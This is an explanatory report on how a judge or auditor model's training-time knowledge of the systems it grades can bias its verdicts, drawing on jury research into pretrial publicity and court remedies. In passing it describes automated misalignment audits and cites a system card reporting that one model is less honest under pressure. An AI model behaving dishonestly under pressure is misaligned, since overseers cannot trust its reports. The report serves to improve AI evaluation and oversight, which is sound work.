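# Prior Exposure in AI Judges and Auditors: Measuring the Bias and Choosing a Remedy

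## How a judge model comes to know about what it judges

A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies the work of another model or of a person. Developers turn to judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program cannot mark an essay or a long conversation against an answer key. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as a formula:

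R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the work being judged. C is the context the evaluator supplies with it, such as instructions, a scoring guide or worked examples. θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and R is the verdict. The verdict is typically a score when X contains one item, a preference when it contains two, and a ranking when it contains more.

Prior exposure is training on material about the system, benchmark or case that the model later judges. An evaluator controls X and C, and so can remove names from the work and change the instructions, but the weights θ are already trained. If the training data contained a hundred articles about the system whose work is now in X, any effect those articles had on the model is in θ, and editing the prompt does not remove it. Courts have a similar problem with jurors who followed a case in the news before the trial.

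### Where the verdicts go

Developers use many verdicts to compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Outside tests of tool use, most recent evaluations of answer quality come from benchmarks that rely on a judge model, according to *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026). Judges also supply rewards in training, where the judge scores a model's answers and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A bias in the judge then passes into the trained model as well as into benchmark results. Other judges review documents, for instance by grading whether a passage answers a search query.

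An auditor model has more freedom because it chooses its own questions and tests when investigating a system, then reports its findings. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes this process in Petri, a widely used auditing framework. To test a researcher's hypothesis about misbehaviour, the auditor invents a scenario, converses with the target model over many turns, and simulates the results of any software tools the target tries to use. A separate judge often scores the outcome. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviours in a publicly reported AI incident. GLM 5.2 served as both auditor and target, and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the target had shown the behaviour in question.

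AI companies use this method at scale. The web summary *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs 2,300 investigation sessions on each model it tests, with an investigator model probing the target and a judge model scoring it on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic's public *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses such an audit to report that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. A modest bias in the judge could create or hide differences that small.

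### From web text to weights

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Anthropic reports that the collection for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Both models then went through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with particular habits and values. The knowledge stored in a model's weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the prompt. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) points out that parametric knowledge is hard to update or correct without expensive retraining.

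A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models in its October 2026 lineup. Opus 3's training data should contain nothing about Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, but a judge from the 2026 lineup could have been trained on a year of reviews of Sonnet 4, leaderboard positions and complaints. So upgrading a judge to a better model usually also increases its exposure to every system already on the market.

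Stated cutoffs are also an imprecise guide to what a model knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, with preference data collected later leaking a little information about subsequent events. Only the release date gives a strict upper bound, though an updated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can still add newer facts. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a developer's cutoff of April 2024, a cutoff of September 2022 reported by the model, and measured boundaries at September 2023 and March 2024.

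Research on ordinary question answering is mixed on whether a model's prior knowledge still matters once the evidence is in the prompt. Augenstein notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments on six models in which adding a passage, relevant or not, led the models to disregard a learned answer in over 60% of cases. In its own tests with a single source in the prompt, four of five models followed that source at least 94% of the time, however certain their stored knowledge was.

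In those experiments, the passage states an answer that the model can copy. A judge comparing two essays has no such answer and must weigh them against each other. A reputation can influence its verdict without contradicting anything in the prompt. The experiments therefore don't show that evidence in the prompt always overrides what a model already knows, and how much reputation influences judges has to be measured on judges directly.

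### A system, a benchmark or a case

A judge can be exposed to information about a system, such as its reputation, its leaderboard rank, or reports of incidents. For example, Anthropic states in the September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The card is public, so a judge trained on web text from late 2026 may well have learned this claim. An evaluator may then ask that judge to score the honesty of Mythos 5.1 from a set of transcripts.

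Exposure can also concern a benchmark, meaning its items, its answers and the scores that models usually get. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studies judges that grade whether passages answer search queries, using public test collections that come with human relevance labels. Its authors acknowledge that the judges may have met those very labels in pretraining. A judge that remembers the labels will agree with the humans whether or not it can assess a passage. (They argue that their design partly guards against this, and that memorised query-passage pairs cannot fully explain the biases they found.)

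A judge model may also know how a case came out. Suppose a law school asks a model to grade student briefs on whether a juror's account of the jury's deliberations can be used to show that another juror lied during jury selection. The US Supreme Court held in *Warger v. Shauers* that it cannot, and Sotomayor's (2014) opinion is freely available online. A model that knows the opinion may find the winning side's arguments stronger than they looked before the decision. The same problem arises when a model judges forecasts of events that have since happened.

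Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) present a finer scale for benchmarks in *DCR*. They compare a model to a student before a final exam, who may have seen the questions reworded, learned something about the exam (such as that most answers are option C), obtained the actual questions, or obtained the questions with the answers. They devised the scale for models that take tests, but it also applies to judges. For example, knowing that top systems score near 80% on a benchmark is information about the exam, and it could make a judge suspicious of a correct solution from a system with a poor record.

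### What to keep apart from exposure

Most of the literature on contamination concerns the model being tested. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, recount that OpenAI's evaluators had found flaws in many of the problems, and that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Xu and colleagues found that adding a sentiment test's items and labels to a small model's training data raised its accuracy from 29% to 95%.

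Contamination of the judge is a different fault from contamination of the system under test, and either can occur without the other. Contamination of the system nearly always raises its score, whereas contamination of the judge can raise or lower any system's score, and can even make grading more accurate if the remembered answer is right. The two faults can also occur together. If the judge and the system learned the same wrong answer from the same web page, the judge approves the error. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, examined 18 models from six families and found that the more a judge and a tested model shared unexpected failures, the more the judge tended to over-endorse that model's answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. Shared training data could cause this dependence, but so could distillation,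 in which one model learns from another's outputs, so the correlation does not by itself measure exposure.

Judges have some well-known biases that don't depend on knowledge of the thing judged. *CDRRM* (2026) lists sensitivity to the order and length of the answers, and inconsistency when the same judge repeats an assessment. A judge that favours the first or longer answer will do so even when nobody has written about either system and the judge therefore has no prior exposure to them. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own, is harder to separate from the effects of exposure, because familiarity with a style also comes from training. It still differs from a belief about a named system, since it can operate when the judge doesn't know who wrote the text.

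Another category is information in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines what happens when a judge sees the score an earlier evaluation gave the same work. Seeing the old score probably has a similar effect to exposure, but the evaluator can delete the score because it is in C.

### The verdict shift

To say how much exposure matters, one needs a quantity. The verdict shift is the change in a verdict that exposure causes when the evidence stays the same:

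verdict shift = E[verdict | evidence, exposed] − E[verdict | evidence, unexposed]

E stands for the average over repeated judgments, because the same judge can answer differently on different runs. If exposed judges give a transcript 6.1 out of 10 on average and otherwise identical unexposed judges give it 6.8, the shift is −0.7. For a yes-or-no verdict, the shift is a difference between two probabilities.

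The definition adapts one from research on memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets of a dataset. For a given example, it takes the average performance on that example of the models trained with it and subtracts the average of those trained without it. The verdict shift replaces performance with the verdict, and the example with material about the judged system.

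The second term is hard to estimate. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats the difference as a causal effect and notes that only one side of it can be observed, because a model either trained on the material or did not. The other side has to be estimated, and *TRAP* (2026) points out that doing this well takes many trained models. A single pair, trained by the same recipe on complementary halves of the data, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. Few people outside a large AI company could train even one such pair at the size of a leading model. Comparing a new judge with an older one is no substitute, since the two differ in ability as well as in what they trained on.

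Researchers therefore estimate exposure indirectly. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) estimates how much a judge is likely to know about an item from how often the item's rarest content word appears in samples of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text per language. This method needs little compute and works when the training data is secret, but it measures how common a topic is, which is weak evidence of whether the model absorbed praise or criticism.

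An average shift near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions, upward for admired systems and downward for notorious ones. The shift also does not show which verdict is correct.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge has to decide which of two systems, A or B, is better at some task. It sees one comparison of their work, and that comparison is twice as probable if B is the better system as it is if A is. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, gives the conclusion:

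final odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

A judge with no prior opinion starts at even odds and, after comparing A and B, finishes at 2:1 for B. Another judge picked up the common view that A is better in training, so it starts at 4:1 for A. The same comparison halves those odds to 2:1 for A. If the verdict is a stated probability that B is better, the first judge gives two thirds and the second gives one third, a verdict shift of −1/3. If each judge must name a winner instead, the verdict changes from B to A.

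More evidence helps, at a price. With further independent comparisons, each favouring B by 2:1, the judges move as follows.

| Comparisons seen | Unexposed judge | Exposed judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 4:1 for A |
| 1 | 2:1 for B | 2:1 for A |
| 2 | 4:1 for B | even |
| 3 | 8:1 for B | 2:1 for B |

The exposed judge needs three comparisons to reach the position the unexposed judge reached after one, but it has made no reasoning error. Both judges interpret the evidence the same way, and if A's reputation is deserved, the exposed judge's conclusion is more likely to be correct.

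Real exposure may also change how the judge reads the evidence, which is harder to justify. If A's reputation leads the judge to overlook its mistakes, the comparison might count as 1:1 instead of 2:1, and the judge stays at 4:1 for A. Human experts are susceptible to this too. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* cites studies in which fingerprint examiners were less likely to report a match after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi. The verdict shift is the sum of the two effects, so it can't be used to work out how much each contributes.

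### Expertise and inadmissible knowledge

Even if the exposed judge can be right more often, whether to use it depends on what the verdict is for. Someone who is deciding which system to buy, and will consult nothing else, should want a judge that uses everything it knows. But an evaluation is usually meant to find out whether A deserves its reputation, and a verdict that is based partly on that reputation cannot test whether it is deserved.

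Suppose a reader of the evaluation shares the common view and starts at 4:1 for A. The evidence alone favours B by 2:1, so a reader given that evidence should end at 2:1 for A. But this reader sees only the exposed judge's verdict of 2:1 for A, mistakes it for new evidence, and ends at 8:1 for A. This counts A's reputation twice, once in the reader's starting odds and once in the verdict, so evidence that favoured B has strengthened the reader's belief in A. If the verdict is then published and enters the next judge's training data, the reputation can be counted again.

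Forensic scientists have faced the same objection, that outside information might make an analyst more accurate. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) replies that a judge or jury cannot weigh an expert's opinion without knowing which part of it is science. Mixing in other information also ruins attempts to validate the method. If polygraph examiners form impressions of the person in front of them, a study of their accuracy does not show how well the tracings alone indicate deception.

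The National Commission on Forensic Science offers a test for what an examiner should be allowed to know, and it transfers well to judge models. Let P be the proposition that the suspect left the fingerprint, NP the proposition that someone else did, and E the features of the prints. Information is relevant to the task if it helps the examiner assess p(E|P) or p(E|NP), the probability of those features under each proposition. The surface that held the print is relevant because a curved surface can distort a print. The suspect's criminal record is irrelevant because, although it may make P more likely, it doesn't affect how the prints should look if P is true.

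In the worked example, knowledge is admissible if it helps the judge get the 2:1 right and inadmissible if it only supplies the 4:1. For example, a judge may use its expertise in a programming language to spot a hidden bug, but it may not mark the code down because the author ranks low on a leaderboard.

American courts instead ask whether information is "external" or "internal" to the jury. As Sotomayor explains, it is external if it is publicity or relates specifically to the case, and internal if it is general experience that jurors bring with them. In *Warger*, a juror's remarks about her daughter's car accident were internal because they contained no information about the collision at issue. For judge models, the legal and forensic tests mostly agree, but the forensic test handles two examples better. The fact that a benchmark item has a wrong answer key is specific to the case and therefore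 external, but a good grader needs it. The legal test would also count the belief that large companies build better models than small ones as internal, since it is general experience, even though it bears only on the prior odds.

Whether a judge's prior knowledge is a problem depends on the task. A judge that remembers the correct answer to a mathematics problem can properly use it to grade a solution. But if the aim is to test whether the judge can grade mathematics, remembering the answer invalidates the test.

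The National Commission on Forensic Science similarly distinguishes between stages of an investigation. Witness statements may guide what to collect at a crime scene but should not influence the comparison of prints, and some laboratories give the two jobs to different people. Applied to AI audits, this would let an auditor model use old incident reports to decide where to probe, while the judge that scores the transcripts does not see them. However, an auditor that searches hardest where a system already has a bad reputation will find more problems there, and the verdict shift does not measure this bias in gathering evidence because it holds the evidence fixed.

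## What pretrial publicity does to jurors, and which court remedies fail

An unexposed comparison, which is hard to obtain for a judge model, is easy to obtain with jurors. A psychologist recruits people who know nothing about a case, gives some of them news stories about the defendant and the others unrelated stories, shows everyone the same trial, and asks for a verdict. Because the stories are assigned at random, the difference between the groups' conviction rates estimates the verdict shift. Psychologists have studied pretrial publicity, meaning media coverage of a case that jurors may see before the trial, since the 1960s. They have also tested most of the remedies that courts rely on, several of which have an obvious counterpart for judge models.

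In *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases* (Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues, 2002), 72 students read an article and then a one-page summary of a lawsuit in which a woman blamed her ovarian cancer on a chemical that had leaked from a company's dump into the local water. Among students whose article was neutral, 46% held the company liable. That rose to 75% among students whose article added that the company had faced similar lawsuits and had tried to hide its pollution, and fell to 25% among those whose article instead added that the woman had earlier ovarian problems, rarely drank tap water and had a record of fraud. With 24 students per group, the percentages are rough, and the drop to 25% narrowly missed statistical significance.

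### The size of the effect

*Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011) reports a meta-analysis by Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe that pooled 99 studies of publicity hostile to the defendant. It measured the correlation (r) between seeing the publicity and judging the defendant guilty, which would be 0 if publicity made no difference. The correlation averaged 0.323 across 37 results from people who had not yet seen a trial, and 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.207) across 68 results from people who had.

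A correlation of 0.163 sounds negligible. If the two groups are the same size, and p is the conviction rate across both, it converts into conviction rates like this:

gap in conviction rates ≈ 2r × √(p(1 − p))

When half of all jurors convict, the gap is about 16 percentage points: 58% of jurors who saw the publicity vote guilty, against 42% of those who did not. In a weaker case, where only 20% convict overall, the gap is 13 points. The same sum for the pretrial results gives 66% against 34%, so trial evidence seems to remove about half of the prejudice. (These are approximations, since some of the studies measured ratings of guilt and not verdicts.)

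A sixteen-point increase in each juror's likelihood of convicting can matter a good deal to a jury's verdict. Locatelli cites Kalven and Zeisel's finding that the majority at the start of deliberation prevails in over 90% of trials. Suppose that all twelve jurors have seen the publicity and make up their minds independently. Raising each juror's chance of favoring conviction from 42% to 58% then raises the chance that at least seven start out for conviction from about 20% to about 61%.

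Effects vary widely around the average. Locatelli gives a 95% prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new study should fall, of −0.222 to 0.550. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one setting in five would have a true effect of zero or less. Some publicity helps the defendant. During the O.J. Simpson case, people who had seen more of Simpson in the media were more likely to think him innocent, apparently because they felt they knew him.

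Part of the variation is predictable. Effects after trial were largest when the evidence was moderately strong, as one would expect if jurors rely on outside information when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. They were larger in homicide cases, smaller for sex offences and non-violent crimes, and smaller when the trial was presented more realistically. Students and members of the public did not differ significantly, although Bornstein and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (1999) found larger effects in community samples than among students. A Purdue University thesis, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, pooled 98 effects and found that hostile publicity raises perceived guilt and publicity favourable to the defendant lowers it. Its effect sizes also depended on whether a study had been published, which is a reason for some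 caution about averages drawn mainly from journals.

### How publicity gets into a verdict

Publicity could change a juror's starting odds, the juror's reading of the evidence, or both. The experiments point to both.

Pretrial publicity affects verdicts partly by shaping jurors' early impression of the defendant. Otto, Penrod and Dexter (1994) told some mock jurors about a defendant's criminal record. According to Locatelli, this made those jurors more likely to see the defendant as a typical criminal, which led to more guilty verdicts.

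The impression then affects how jurors interpret the evidence. Psychologists explain this in two ways. In predecisional distortion, a juror who already leans towards one side interprets each new piece of testimony in that side's favour. In the story model, jurors build a narrative of what happened, starting from the publicity, and give less weight to testimony that doesn't fit it. *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* (Ruva and Guenther, 2017) found the pattern that both accounts predict. Mock jurors watched the trial of a woman charged with murdering her husband. Those who had read hostile stories about her a week earlier interpreted the evidence in the prosecution's favour, and those who had read hostile stories about the husband interpreted it in her favour.

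A longer trial will not necessarily remove the prejudice if publicity changes how much weight jurors give testimony. Honess, Charman and Levi (2003) had people in England watch a six-hour re-enactment of a fraud trial over several days and record their thoughts as they watched. Participants who remembered emotional coverage of the case, such as the harm to victims, reasoned differently about the evidence throughout and convicted more often. Remembering factual coverage, such as the sums of money involved, had no such effect.

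Jurors also confuse their sources. In an experiment by Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007), jurors who had read about the case and then deliberated were more likely to mistake details from the news for testimony. Jurors who make this error may treat a claim that nobody cross-examined as testimony. But this is probably the least important of the three mechanisms. Ruva and Guenther found more of these errors among readers of hostile stories about the defendant, but the differences between groups were small and everyone remembered the trial well. Their statistical analysis linked publicity to guilt ratings through jurors' interpretation of the evidence and their view of the defendant's credibility. However, jurors gave those ratings after deliberating, so a verdict they had already reached could have shaped them.

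### Three remedies in one experiment

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) tested delay, instructions and deliberation on the same case. Most of their mock jurors were members of the public who were eligible for jury service. The experimenters compared factual publicity, which reported the defendant's earlier convictions and some inadmissible physical evidence, with emotional publicity, which reported a hit-and-run charge. Participants saw the trial either straight after the publicity or after a delay, then either decided alone or deliberated as a jury. The experimenters also tested an instruction, given at the end of the trial, to ignore the publicity.

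The instruction did not reduce the bias. Locatelli reports that publicity had a stronger effect on jurors who deliberated than on those who decided alone. Delay reduced guilty verdicts among people who had seen the factual publicity, but not among those who had seen the emotional kind, who still convicted more often than people who had not seen it.

One explanation is that a juror forgets a list of prior convictions but keeps a feeling about the sort of person the defendant is. This fits the evidence that an impression can outlast the facts that created it. Still, the experiment compared one factual story with one emotional story, and a hit-and-run charge differs from a criminal record in more than emotional force.

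### Delay

A court that grants a continuance postpones the trial so that publicity can fade. Apart from Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's finding on factual publicity, little evidence supports this remedy. Davis (1986) found that publicity had the same effect whether people saw it immediately before the trial or a week earlier. In Steblay and colleagues' 1999 meta-analysis, studies with longer delays found larger effects. This doesn't show that waiting increases prejudice, because those studies may have differed in other ways, such as using real coverage of real crimes. Even if publicity does fade during the delay, reporters often return to the case when the trial opens.

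### Telling jurors to disregard it

Judges can easily instruct jurors to decide on the trial evidence alone and to ignore anything they have heard elsewhere, and American courts presume that jurors comply. Much of the research concerns a related problem, inadmissible evidence that jurors hear during the trial. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes the main meta-analysis, by Steblay and colleagues (2006), which covered more than 40 studies. The meta-analysis found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after jurors were told to disregard it.

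Bornstein and colleagues tested the instruction against pretrial publicity in a second experiment, with 202 students and the same cancer lawsuit. Some students heard the instruction after the trial summary, some heard it both before and after, and some never heard it. The early warning was included because it might work better if jurors hear it before they start interpreting evidence. Of the students who had read the hostile article, 79% held the company liable, against 53% of those who had read the neutral one. Liable verdicts were 55% among students who heard the instruction twice and 74% among those who never heard it, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the instruction also lowered liable verdicts among students who had read the neutral article, and the gap between the two groups of readers did not narrow significantly. With about 34 students in each combination of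 article and instruction, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

The instruction seems to have made all the students more reluctant to find against the company, whether or not they had read the hostile article. If the experimenters had instructed only those who read it, they would have seen liable verdicts fall and might have concluded that the instruction reduced bias. To distinguish a reduction in bias from general leniency, a study of any remedy also has to give it to people who were never exposed.

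Psychologists have several explanations for why instructions fail. A juror who resents the order may use the information deliberately, a response called reactance. A juror who tries to obey may have to keep checking for the forbidden thought, which keeps it in mind. Locatelli's review includes some evidence for reactance. Wolf and Montgomery (1977) found that a stronger admonition made mock jurors rely more on inadmissible information and report a greater desire to use it. Lee, Krauss and Lieberman (2005) found that a strong admonition did not affect verdicts but made jurors more confident in them.

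### When instructions do work

The reason a judge gives for disregarding evidence seems to matter more than how forcefully the judge gives the instruction. Kassin and Sommers (1997) let mock jurors hear a recorded confession, which the judge then ruled inadmissible. Jurors who were told that the police had obtained the tape illegally used it anyway, while those who were told that it was barely audible reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard it. Across studies, Steblay and colleagues also found that instructions were least effective when they gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained.

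Jurors appear willing to disregard information when they have reason to think it is wrong, but they are much less willing when it is probably true and they are not allowed to use it. This matters for pretrial publicity because a good deal of it is true.

Locatelli's own experiment had mixed results. Participants read a news article about the defendant's confession, criminal record or resistance to arrest, or a neutral article, and then a transcript of an assault trial. Some were then given the strongest version of an instruction to ignore publicity, which added that publicity can be unreliable. This version increased guilty verdicts among participants who had read about the confession, but stronger instructions weakened the publicity's influence on those who had read about the criminal record. Perhaps a general remark about unreliable news gives a juror no particular reason to doubt this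 confession, whereas an inaudible tape is plainly unreliable.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four ways to get jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence: making them suspicious of it, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to disregarding it, and having them write advice to future jurors. The first experiment tested every combination and found that the four worked best together. The second compared jurors who received all four with jurors who heard the evidence and a standard instruction, jurors who heard the evidence without objection, and jurors who never heard it. Jurors who received all four had significantly lower conviction rates than the other groups.

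This is the most encouraging result for instructions, but it has a weakness that Bornstein and colleagues' design avoided. Everyone who received the package had first heard the forbidden evidence, so the package may have lowered convictions partly by making jurors more lenient in general. A remedy should also bring the conviction rate to that of jurors who never heard the evidence, because a lower rate would mean a new bias toward acquittal.

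### Whether professional judges do better

Inadmissible information can influence judges too, although many courts assume that judges, with their legal training, daily practice and respect for the rules of evidence, can ignore what jurors cannot. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave sitting judges hypothetical cases. Several kinds of inadmissible information influenced the judges' decisions, including a party's settlement demand, a privileged lawyer-client conversation, an alleged rape victim's sexual history and a plaintiff's criminal record. This happened even when the judges had been reminded that the information was inadmissible or had ruled it so themselves.

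The judges succeeded in two situations. They ignored information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel, and they decided whether there had been probable cause for a search without being swayed by what the search turned up, which is hard to do in hindsight. These successes surprised the researchers. Well-developed rules of criminal procedure may have helped the judges in both situations, but familiar rules also cover the privileged conversation and the settlement demand, which the judges failed to ignore.

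In an earlier study by Landsman and Rakos (1994), judges and mock jurors considered the same product liability case. Both groups found the defendant liable more often after seeing damaging information, whether or not they had been told to exclude it. Expertise by itself offers little protection and seems to help only with particular kinds of decision.

### Deliberation

Courts expect jurors to correct each other during deliberation, for example by pointing out that a supposed fact came from television and not from a witness. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this happens, and Locatelli's meta-analysis found no significant overall effect of deliberation. Most early studies exposed every member of a jury to the same publicity, so no juror was in a position to correct it.

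Ruva and Guenther therefore used 648 student jurors on 126 juries to compare uniform juries with mixed ones, in which about half of the members had read something different. Before deliberating, 68% of those who had read hostile stories about the defendant voted guilty, while 74% of those who had read hostile stories about the victim voted not guilty. Uniform juries largely kept these leanings. When juries mixed readers of anti-defendant stories with people who had read nothing relevant, the unexposed jurors moved towards the exposed jurors' views, and verdicts closely resembled those of fully exposed juries.

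Mixing did reduce the bias from anti-victim stories. Among jurors who had read those stories, 84% on uniform juries voted not guilty after deliberation, compared with 64% on mixed juries. This could support using balanced juries, but a court would have to know each juror's slant to assemble one.

Ruva and Coy (2020), in *Your bias is rubbing off on me*, repeated the design with 495 students on 96 juries and a different case, the trial of a babysitter over the death of a baby. This time, deliberation made jurors who had read hostile stories about the babysitter more lenient, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had read nothing relevant. Stories that blamed the baby's parents had a lasting effect. According to the University of South Florida, juries on which everyone had read those stories acquitted every time, whereas juries on which everyone had read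 the anti-defendant stories convicted 38% of the time. On mixed juries, the belief that the parents were to blame spread to members who had not read the stories blaming them.

So which way deliberation moves a jury depends on the case. Discussion may make jurors more lenient by reminding them of reasonable doubt, which counteracts publicity against the defendant but adds to the effect of publicity that favors the defendant. The trial in this experiment lasted 21 minutes and the deliberation 25, and longer discussion might have changed the outcome.

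Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022), in *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?*, studied the deliberations of 63 mock juries. Exposed jurors passed on their bias mainly by discussing the trial evidence in a slanted way. The make-up of the jury did not affect how often jurors corrected each other's references to publicity, or whether the corrections worked. A rule against mentioning the news would therefore leave much of this bias in place, because jurors can pass it on while discussing only testimony.

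### Choosing different jurors

In voir dire, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors and remove those who seem unable to be fair. The judge usually asks a group general questions, but may question people one at a time in a heavily publicised case. Knowing about the case does not disqualify anyone. Since the treason trial of Aaron Burr in 1807, American courts have asked whether a juror is actually biased, and in practice they rely heavily on the juror's own assurance of impartiality.

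Such assurances are poor evidence of impartiality. Ruva (2024), in *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions*, concludes that the many jurors who believe they can ignore what they have read are typically wrong, as are the many judges who believe they can restore an exposed juror's impartiality. Bornstein and colleagues cite two experiments, by Kerr and colleagues (1991) and by Dexter, Cutler and Moran (1992), in which voir dire was relatively ineffective. Butler (2007) found that people who would qualify for a jury in a death penalty case remembered more of the publicity than people whose views on the death penalty would exclude them. They were also more likely to think the defendant guilty and to expect the defendant to get a fair trial.

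Asking prospective jurors what they know about a case seems more useful. Locatelli reviews surveys that measured familiarity with a case in several ways, and people who knew more were usually more likely to believe the defendant guilty. But excluding everyone who knows about a famous case leaves a jury of people who pay little attention to the news.

Courts can also move the trial (a change of venue) or bring in jurors from elsewhere (a change of venire). Both remedies aim to limit jurors' exposure instead of asking them to overcome it. Nietzel and Dillehay (1983) compared residents of the trial county with residents of other counties in four cases. Those in the trial county had generally heard more about the case and were more likely to think the defendant guilty. Ruva and Coy rate voir dire and a change of venue as the most promising remedies, although they criticise how courts decide who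 is biased.

However, moving a trial can change the demographics of the jury pool as well as its exposure to publicity. The trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King was moved to a predominantly white community, where the jury acquitted them, and critics blamed the move for the verdict. Cost is another obstacle to moving trials. *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*, a study of capital cases, found that courts rarely changed the venue despite overwhelmingly negative coverage, and that their decisions seemed largely unrelated to the amount of publicity or how prejudicial it was.

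### Teaching jurors about bias

The federal court for the Western District of Washington made a video to teach jurors about implicit bias, which people do not notice in themselves. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the video also reduces the effects of pretrial publicity. In the study, 330 students read either publicity or unrelated articles, then watched a murder trial about nine days later. Some saw the video first. Students who read the publicity were more likely to convict and found the defendant less credible, and the video did not reduce either effect. *Trial by Tabloid* suggests that training aimed specifically at publicity might do better. The result does not show how well the video works against implicit bias.

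### Whether the laboratory results hold in real trials

*Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (Kerr, 1994) reviews research on four remedies, which are delay, voir dire, instructions and deliberation, and concludes that, with few exceptions, the research calls all of them into question. The best-known dissenters are Jon Bruschke and Loges, who studied real trials. According to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, their 1999 study of federal murder trials found equal conviction rates in cases with heavy publicity and cases with none, and the highest rate in cases with a little. Among convicted defendants, those whose cases received more publicity tended to get longer sentences. A second study, of murder and bank robbery cases in three cities, had similar results.

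Bruschke argues that several features of the experiments inflate the effect. Participants typically reach a verdict within weeks of reading the news, whereas a real trial may follow the arraignment by six months to two years. In a study Bruschke cites to show how much people forget, participants read three front-page stories that named a notorious criminal 17 times, and two weeks later only one participant could recall the name. But forgetting the name may not remove the bias, since a juror may recognise it in court, and an impression can survive without the details.

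Freedman, Martin and Mota (1998) identified another possible artefact. They found that publicity affected only mock jurors who had stated an opinion on guilt before the trial, perhaps because people like to stay consistent with what they have said. But when Locatelli and colleagues checked this across their 68 post-trial results, asking for an early opinion made no difference.

The studies of real trials also have problems. Bruschke and Loges counted articles but didn't record whether they were hostile. Famous cases also differ from obscure ones in other ways. Bruschke himself suggests that publicity may bring a defendant more resources, and a better defence could cancel out real prejudice among jurors. Devine and colleagues (2009) surveyed judges, lawyers and jurors in Indiana trials and found a relationship between publicity and verdicts after allowing for the strength of the evidence.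 When they divided the cases by strength of evidence, the relationship was significant only where the evidence was moderately strong, which matches the laboratory findings. Their measure of publicity was also crude, since it relied on whether the judge reported significant publicity or the removal of jurors because of it.

Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, tried to combine the realism of a court case with the control of an experiment. They followed the prosecution of three New York police officers over the fatal shooting of Sean Bell. The coverage included support for both sides. During the trial, mock jurors completed six online sessions over ten weeks, with summaries of the testimony. One group was 115 New Yorkers who had seen the coverage in daily life, starting 14 months before the trial. The other was 156 people in Boston, where 5% knew of the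 case, compared with 85% in New York. The researchers gave the Boston group five or ten articles that favoured one side.

| Group | Favoured the prosecution: found an officer guilty | Favoured the defence: found an officer guilty |
|---|---|---|
| New York, natural exposure | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Boston, assigned articles | 62.8% | 40% |

The differences persisted through the evidence, the closing arguments and the judge's instructions. The full paper, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), also reports that people who had seen more publicity tended to be more biased.

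The New York figures are less persuasive than the Boston ones. Trial consultant Ken Broda-Bahm points out that the researchers seem to have classified New Yorkers by their initial bias, so the result could just show that people who began with a bias kept it. People who distrusted the police may also have sought out coverage that agreed with them. And because the story stayed in the news, the 14 months don't isolate the effect of delay. In Boston the researchers chose the articles, so the 23-point gap is better evidence that coverage influences jurors. But that gap compares two opposite slants, and the shift from a neutral starting point would be smaller. The summaries lasted about 30 minutes per session, far less than the testimony in the real trial.

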